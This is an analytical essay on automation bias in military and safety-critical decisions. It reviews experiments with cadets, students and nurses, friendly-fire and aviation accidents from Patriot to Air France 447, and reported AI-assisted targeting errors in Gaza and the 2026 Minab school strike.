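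The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the army. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025. Three years of using chatbots could well have changed how much people rely on AI, which is what the experiment measures. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay does not matter much because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, which is true but does not address reliance on AI. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. American university students surveyed in 2025 would have been a better comparison group.

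The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, averaging 0.41 on the background index against 0.25. But once the statistical model took account of which group people belonged to, their AI background had no detectable relationship with their errors. Something about being a cadet seems to have protected them from following bad advice, and it may not have been their knowledge of AI.

The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that the cadets were well calibrated. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but the label in this experiment did not indicate accuracy, because the researchers made the advice wrong about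 half the time under both descriptions. An officer who relies on test results can still misjudge a system if the tests took place in another climate or against another enemy.

### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates of deference. Participants saw eight greyscale aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

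The robot's opinions were random. It had introduced itself as fallible, and participants never learned whether anyone's answers were correct. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67.3%. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

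These rates are not directly comparable with the 3.9% or even the 8.3% for the cadets. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed with the participant, whether or not the robot was right. Their participants also had nothing left to check, so they had to trust either a fading memory or the robot. Those who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answer, at about 49 out of 100 in the first experiment, against 66 for those who kept their answer. The results apply better to an operator who has lost sight of a vehicle than to one who can zoom in on it. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to model real military procedures.

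In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Because they thought the robot was better, it made sense to change their answers when it disagreed. When two independent observers disagree on a yes-or-no question, the better bet is whichever is more accurate in general. But the participants had no good grounds for thinking the robot was better, and its frequent disagreement was a clue that it wasn't. Someone who is right 72% of the time should find that a good adviser usually agrees with her, and an adviser who disagrees half the time is probably guessing. This would be hard to notice in 12 rounds, but a staff that kept records over hundreds of cases could notice it.

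The robot's appearance and physical presence made little difference. People deferred equally to a life-sized robot in the room and to the same robot on a screen. In the online experiment, they reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and in 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. Making military software less humanlike would therefore probably do little to reduce deference. Participants showed some restraint about killing, as they were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies".

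### What officers report about their trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied people more senior than cadets, but he has measured their attitudes instead of their performance. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on his October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which examined what shapes their trust in AI used for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters.

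Lushenko varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technology, including its use, results and oversight (*Trust but Verify*, Modern War Institute, 2024). Service members were generally doubtful about teaming with such machines in a hypothetical war with a near-peer adversary, and their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. A survey of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow suggests similar attitudes. Kahn and colleagues summarise this research as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of its proper use and oversight.

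This suggests that American officers are not naive about AI, but it doesn't show that they would catch a bad recommendation. Skitka's students also had a low opinion of their aid and still followed it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, says that officers can approve these technologies without trusting them, and calls this a serious problem. If so, an officer's approval of a system and her stated trust in it are poor evidence of each other.

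People can also be wrong about how a tool affects them. The evaluation group METR found in 2025 that software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is a good reason not to depend on users' own reports of how much they rely on a tool.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

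Most of the studies above compare people with and without advice, or with different kinds of adviser. Joint Activity Testing instead examines how people perform when the AI they use is very good, mediocre and very bad. Its developers describe a medical example in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

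Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The score could fall by more than 100% because it measured how much more concerned participants were about emergencies than about other patients. If nurses rated emergencies three points higher on average without AI, for example, a fall of 100% would mean that they rated both groups the same, and a fall of 120% would mean that they rated emergencies 0.6 points lower than other patients.

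Nurses did not reliably make up for the algorithm's weaknesses. Some of the cases that confused the algorithm were easy for nurses working alone, but they misjudged those cases after seeing its misleading prediction. Adding notes about the relevant data to the prediction made no significant difference, which suggests that an explanation beside each recommendation may not be enough to prevent such errors.

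These percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't show whether the tool would help or harm patients overall, which depends on how often it misleads. Nearly all the participants were students, who rated records with no patient in front of them. Still, military buyers could copy the method, since a trial that reports only a staff's average performance with a system wouldn't show how they perform when it fails.

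### Whether training and knowledge help

The best evidence for training is still an experiment in Skitka's NASA report. She randomly assigned people to different kinds of training before they used the flight simulator, so differences between the groups probably reflect the training. People who were told they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. People who were told they must check followed 3.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who were also taught about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed 2.59.

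The lesson took a few minutes, and people who received it followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than people given ordinary training. But they still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and the lesson did not reduce omission errors. Skitka tested people straight after the lesson, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last until a deployment months later.

The evidence for general education about AI is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn's large survey suggests that it may help people judge when to accept advice, but the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who seek it out may differ in other ways. The cadet study found no separate effect of AI background. The developers of Joint Activity Testing say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

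People with a positive view of AI may also be at greater risk of being misled by it, according to research by Sophie Nightingale and her colleagues described in Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*. This is far from settled, because their participants were judging faces and the cadet study found no such relationship. But an introductory course that mainly taught officers what AI can do could plausibly leave them in the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where people changed their answers most. An army with only an hour for training would do better to teach the specific ways people go wrong with the system they are about to use.

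### What nobody has measured well

The recent military experiments deal almost entirely with commission errors. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omission errors because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers. The main figures here for omission errors still come from the students in Skitka's research, who were watching four gauges. An air defence crew watches far more than that, and a test of bad advice cannot show how often such a crew would miss an aircraft that the software had ignored.

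The modern studies also test people alone. Skitka compared individuals with pairs, but pairs lack the ranks, specialists and standing procedures of a targeting staff. A junior analyst may doubt a recommendation but keep quiet because a colonel has accepted it. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams, particularly on what happens when official procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

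The experiments were also too short to show how fatigue affects checking over a long campaign. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, including ten identifications, and Skitka's students flew for a little over an hour. The staff behind the American strikes on Iran worked for 38 days, and they probably checked the last targets less carefully than the first.

The participants' decisions also could not hurt anyone. The cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points. Real stakes might make people more careful, or they might make sharing the blame with a machine more comforting. In the engine fire scenario, the distance to the nearest airport did not affect the students' choices, but the danger was hypothetical.

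Perhaps the most important difference is how often the advice was wrong. In the aircraft studies it was wrong half the time, and Holbrook's robot gave random advice. No military would knowingly buy a system that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets' low error rates might therefore rise after months of working with software that is nearly always right. To find out, researchers would have to give serving officers a system that is correct 98% of the time, have them use it for weeks, and count how many of its errors they catch.

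## Earlier cases in air defence, missile warning and aviation

In real accidents, unlike in the experiments, the equipment usually works and the crews often fear for their lives. An inquiry can establish what the screen showed, what the crew could have known and what they did next. Accidents can't show how often people trust a machine too much, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew notices a mistake and moves on.

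### The British Tornado

Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode (consent), whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it (veto).

On 23 March 2003, near the start of the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its display that indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no answer. The crew had about a minute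 to decide, and fired. The interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The crew had complied with the rules of engagement. The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, starting with the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado because they covered the many types of missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

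The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also couldn't query aircraft using the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because it did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself.

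The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught them to recognise generic threats, but not to identify false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

People often cite the Tornado shootdown as a case of automation bias, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* does too. But that paper's definition requires contrary evidence within the operator's reach, and the Patriot crew had very little. The software had already used the missing IFF reply to choose the label on the screen, so the missing reply added no further evidence, though it seemed to confirm the label.

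Accounts differ on how much the crew could have done. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, while the Ministry of Defence says that the crew launched the missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time available at less than ten seconds rather than a minute. With a minute, the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery whether any friendly aircraft were nearby, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the label.

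### The Navy F/A-18

Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders wanted a "second look" before any further launches. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

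On 2 April, two U.S. Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of U.S. Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also classified the jet as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it defended. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

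Agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed because both used the same kind of radar and software, so the same problem could mislead both. Hawley says that the missile track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

There are three versions of what happened next. Central Command's summary says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, says that the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In Hawley's version, the tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare to fire. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the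 first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile at the predicted location, but its own seeker detected the F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

Hawley's version is the most detailed, though he published it fourteen years later. If he is right, the commanders' safeguard was badly designed, because the same order both prepared a launcher and released its missile, so the director passed the checkpoint without knowing it. If the Center for Naval Analyses is right, this was a straightforward commission error. In each version, staff had accepted the false track by the time anyone gave an order.

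Investigators also disagreed about blame. Central Command's inquiry found violations of standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the command decided against disciplinary action. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

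### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard tracked in a war would have been hostile, and a warhead that got through could have destroyed a city. Patriot works lower down, where many friendly aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

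That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. The apparent success convinced the Army that the automatic mode worked. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on it, but the warning had no effect. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Later tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this.

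In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened other skills, including some that crews needed to keep track of friendly aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and said Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

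The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, which did not occur. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The system could be very accurate and still dangerous because there were so few real missiles. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, but with only nine real missiles to shoot at, those two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. A crew told that Patriot almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile could therefore be far too confident in any particular missile symbol. The anti-radiation label had an even worse record, since the only target with that label that American Patriot crews shot down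 was the Tornado.

The Army did gain something from trusting the system. The Board judged that Patriot had intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths. Slower, more sceptical crews might have let one through.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A crew that can't tell when the software is wrong has no basis for refusing, so its approval or silence doesn't indicate whether the software is right. One could test this by asking how many launches would have gone differently with nobody at the console. It may be that none of the 11 engagements of 2003 would have, though a list of engagements leaves out any launches that crews stopped.

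Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for the Army's crews would be. The job demands constant vigilance from people who have almost nothing to do. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When the Army tested improved software and a larger command post in 2006, mistaken shootdowns were still too frequent. However, the test unit's training had gone badly, so the test doesn't show what a well-trained crew could do.

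The other remedies had problems too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission first. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop, but Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war.

According to Brookings, the Army later required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. That rule would not necessarily have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the software had labelled one an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile.

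### USS Vincennes

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Iran. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The crew shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

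The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence reports had warned of an assault that weekend. An analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought an F-14 fighter was descending to attack them.

The Vincennes crew needed to trust their equipment more, so excessive trust in machines is not the only problem. Training crews to discount their displays more quickly could make accidents like the Vincennes shootdown more likely, even if it prevented another like the Tornado's.

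It's less clear that the crew distrusted Aegis, which the label "algorithm aversion" implies. A person has to notice a machine's advice to reject it, and crew members who expected an attack may have misread the numbers in front of them. Aegis may not have given any advice at all. Kahn and colleagues say that it identified the aircraft as civilian, but they also explain that in its manual mode sailors assign the identities themselves, using the aircraft's position, speed and signals. If Vincennes was in that mode, the system supplied correct data and the crew drew the wrong conclusion. A clearer display of whether an aircraft was climbing would then have helped more than changing how much the crew trusted the system.

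### Army and Navy doctrine

Patriot and Aegis can both identify aircraft automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire unless somebody intervenes, which is a form of advance authorisation. Kahn and colleagues argue that the US Army and Navy used these similar systems very differently.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | People identify contacts even when the system could do so |
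| People involved | Two in a van, linked to a battalion headquarters | Several qualified officers and sailors in one room |
| What training taught | Trust the system without question | Equipment can fail, and the watch team is responsible |

Doctrine is a plausible cause of the Patriot shootdowns. The crews followed Army teaching when they fired quickly based on how the software had labelled the target. The Defense Science Board also blamed the way the Army operated the system.

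The argument that Navy doctrine protects against such errors is weaker. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns sailors that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning, but the same passage says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that instruction would probably have shot down the Tornado too, even if it distrusted the IFF equipment.

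In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg made a mistake very like Patriot's when it shot down an American F/A-18F returning to its carrier in the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both crew members survived. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, Navy investigators blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", which presumably means people did not challenge one another firmly enough. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just come on duty and did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning.

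The carrier group's staff did not catch the error in time either. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), their first sign of serious trouble came when the group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the ship had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile, before a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

A comparison of a few accidents can't isolate the effect of doctrine. Ships have more people than Patriot vans and face different threats, and nobody has published the number of correct Aegis decisions to compare with the mistakes. The Gettysburg shootdown in 2024 weakened the argument that Army doctrine led crews to accept bad labels while Navy doctrine led them to override good data. Crews in both services shot down friendly aircraft when IFF failed and they lacked a full picture of the sky. Doctrine probably matters less than whether the crew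 can get that picture in time.

### Stanislav Petrov

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the Soviet Union was already on alert for retaliation after its forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, including an American congressman.

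Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. The system then showed four more launches. Petrov correctly reported that the alarm was false. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

Petrov later said he had relied on things the system did not take into account. He expected the Americans to begin a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the system was new and thought it unreliable. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, although any missiles might not yet have been in its view.

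Even without those clues, he had good reason to doubt the alarm because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and that the system would detect any attack but also gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. False alarms would then outnumber real warnings by about 100 to 1, so an alarm would mean only about a 1% chance of an attack. The small number of missiles made an attack even less likely. The Patriot crew could have reasoned the same way if someone had told them how few anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to fire and how many friendly aircraft were returning.

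Petrov's case does not prove that a person in the loop will catch the machine's errors. He is famous because he was right, and if the Americans had launched a small first wave, the same reasoning would have delayed a true warning. He also had minutes to think, and his job was to report an attack, not to fire back, whereas a Patriot operator who waited for more evidence risked dying if the threat was real.

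### Two airliners and the design of controls

Airline pilots have far more training than Patriot crews had, so their accidents show more clearly what design contributes. Kahn and colleagues compare the two main manufacturers. Airbus software normally prevents a pilot from taking the aircraft outside safe limits, while Boeing software warns the pilot but lets her override it.

Boeing's approach of giving pilots the final say failed in the 737 MAX. The company added software called MCAS to keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots could override it in principle, but this was of little use because Boeing had not explained the software properly and they had barely heard of it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and a third flight narrowly avoided crashing. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots on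 the three flights responded in different ways, none of which matched what Boeing had assumed when it assessed the danger.

Air France Flight 447 shows a weakness in the Airbus approach. In June 2009 it was flying on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice made its speed readings inconsistent. The autopilot switched off, leaving the crew in control. According to Breaking Defense, the junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick. In the normal flight mode the software would have overridden any dangerous input, but the aircraft was now in an emergency mode that the pilots had experienced only in simulators. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

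The crew received a correct stall warning and did not act on it. The French investigation prompted debate about how pilots could ignore such a warning. Kahn and colleagues partly blame the many other alerts that came with it. A designer who adds a warning for every fault may therefore make the most important one harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues also mention the concern that years of software protection had weakened pilots' skills.

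In both Air France 447 and Hawley's account of the F/A-18, someone took an action whose effect depended on the system's mode, and seems to have lost track of which mode it was in. The pilot pulled back on the stick, which would normally have been safe, and the tactical director gave an order that would have been safe if the batteries had not been in automatic mode. Designers can reduce such errors by displaying the mode prominently or, better, by making dangerous actions always look different from routine ones.

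### Sorting the cases

The Tornado appears twice in the table below because the people on the ground and the people in the aircraft made different errors.

| Case | What the equipment indicated | What people did | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Patriot crew | Wrongly, an incoming missile | Fired | Commission error, with little contrary evidence available |
| Tornado, aircrew | No warning that IFF had failed | Flew the normal route home | Omission error |
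| F/A-18, 2003 | Wrongly, an incoming missile | Accepted the track and readied the launchers | Commission error, and on Hawley's account confusion about the mode |
| Vincennes | Correctly, a climbing aircraft | Reported a descending fighter and fired | Misreading or rejection of correct data |
| Gettysburg | IFF was malfunctioning | Mistook a friendly jet for a missile | Misidentification; how far the crew relied on automation is unclear |
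| Petrov | Wrongly, five missile launches | Reported a false alarm | None |
| 737 MAX | MCAS activated when it should not have | Failed to counter it in time on two flights | Poor design and communication |
| Air France 447 | Correctly, a stall | Kept pulling back | Failure to act on a correct warning, and probably confusion about the mode |

Only the Patriot cases are clear commission errors, in which operators act on incorrect automated output, and even the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little chance of discovering that the system had misidentified it. Telling people to trust machines less would not have helped the Vincennes crew or the pilots of Air France 447.

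An intent check would have helped in even fewer of these cases. The crews that shot down the Tornado and the Iranian airliner meant to fire and would have confirmed it. The check would have been most likely to help in the F/A-18 case, if Hawley is right that the tactical director did not mean to fire. Asking him whether he wanted to launch now could have exposed the misunderstanding, but he might well have said yes, because two batteries and his own staff were telling him that a missile was incoming.

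## AI-assisted targeting and intelligence errors since 2023

Investigators eventually told the public what Patriot crews saw on their screens in 2003, but militaries have published almost nothing comparable about the targeting software they have used since 2023. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, who rely heavily on unnamed sources and disagree about why the errors happened. Automation bias is one explanation, but commanders may also have knowingly accepted the risk, the information may have been wrong before software processed it, or the number of strikes may simply have grown.

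### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender early in the Gaza war to pick out suspected militants for bombing. It cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), +972 reported that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices despite evidence that as many as 10% of those choices were wrong. Some officers said they checked little more than whether the target was a man.

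The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Both sides therefore accept that Lavender exists and that analysts used it. They disagree about whether it produced what amounted to a list of people to kill, and about how much checking followed. The denial doesn't fully answer the accusation, because officers can skip an examination that the rules require, and the six officers said this happened. But the six may not be typical of the army, and nobody outside it has seen the records that could settle the matter, such as how often analysts rejected a name.

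According to +972, the 10% figure came from the army's own check of a sample of people whom Lavender had marked, so it means that about one marked person in ten was not a militant or had only a loose connection to one. An error rate of 10% among all civilians in Gaza would have meant around 200,000 people wrongly marked. The figure measures only errors in choosing the target and does not count other people in the building.

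The New York Times found in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules after the attack but said it had followed the law.

This limit may matter more than the error rate. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on men whom software has marked, ten of them wrongly, and each strike also kills two bystanders. The strikes kill 210 civilians, including the ten men marked wrongly. Perfect identification would cancel ten strikes and save 30 people, while halving the number of bystanders killed per strike would save 100. At this error rate, halving bystander deaths saves more lives as long as more than one bystander dies for every four strikes.

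If the officers' account is accurate, "automation bias" poorly describes most of what happened. Somebody measured the error rate, judged it tolerable and let the checks stay brief. Officers who approved names quickly were then following policy, and training them about mental shortcuts would not have changed much. The army as a whole arguably relied on Lavender more than the stakes justified, which fits the definition of automation bias, but fixing that would depend more on changing the policy than on making officers more alert.

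The software probably made that policy easier to carry out. An army can bomb thousands of junior fighters in their homes only if it can find them, and analysts working by hand would presumably have spent their time on more important people.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that found the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Images from December 2025 show people playing in the school yard, according to Xinhua's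 *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's reporting. An analyst looking at a recent image would have had good reason to doubt that the building was still part of the base.

Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg's investigation found that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

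The United States was almost certainly responsible for the strike on the school. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next to the school, and reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. The military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

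The Pentagon has not published its review, so almost everything known about the causes of the strike comes from leaks. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that, according to members of Congress, the officer in charge submitted a first version in April and Central Command, which runs the war, has held on to it. President Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake might have led to the strike, but also said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

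#### The outdated entry

According to the leaks, the targeting information was old. In June, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that an intelligence analyst had recorded in 2019 that a site listed as a naval base was now a school. The analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the site several times in the following years without correcting the entry. Targeting staff also used pictures that nobody had updated for seven years. Manson's article also appeared in Russian as The Wall Street Journal's *Обо всем знали* (2026), although the text is Bloomberg's.

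The building had plainly changed, but the correction never reached the official database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and depends on people entering changes by hand. At least two of the databases in which analysts make notes on images have never been linked to it. The Decoder reports that MARS, MIDB's more automated replacement, is years behind schedule.

Few people were looking for such mistakes. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. A former Pentagon employee told TribLive that staff knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. Central Command's spokesman denied reports that the command had only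 one person doing this work, but would not give further details.

#### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN reported in July that the databases had displayed warnings. According to Xinhua's summary, both MIDB and MARS indicated that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes the warnings as part of the platform on which staff developed targets. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

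Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets just before the war and in its first weeks. Staff had too little time to update every entry, so they started with the targets that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They did not update many less important entries, including the Minab site, and some of these entries contained information that was ten years old.

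This order of work was reasonable for protecting American troops but poor for protecting civilians. Missile launchers move, so somebody has to check their position again before firing, whereas an old entry for a building still gives accurate coordinates even if the people inside have changed. The missile can then hit exactly the point the staff chose, so the error will not show up as a miss.

Updating every target in time may have been impossible. After relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence agencies updated several thousand old targets there, which Manson reports took more than a year. If they updated 3,000 targets in 400 days, they averaged 7.5 a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. At the pace of the North Korea updates, updating 1,000 targets would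 have taken about 133 days.

The comparison is rough, since the agencies may have had other work and the targets may have been harder. But it suggests that commanders had to either attack fewer targets or attack some that nobody had rechecked. They could also have asked for one recent picture of each fixed site near a town instead of a full update. That would probably have taken a small fraction of the time, and it might have been enough in Minab.

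The warning may also have been too general to help. If nearly every Iranian entry carried it, an officer could not have used it to distinguish the school from a base that had not changed in 20 years. The officer would have had to delay the whole list or ignore the warning.

#### Whether AI was to blame

Accounts of the software's role in the strike have changed over time. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but thought a common human error was more likely. They said Claude, the language model then used with Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report in which Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role.

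In September, Bloomberg reported a different account from officials involved in the unpublished review. They listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not rule out overreliance, because a person can make the final decision by accepting whatever the software recommends.

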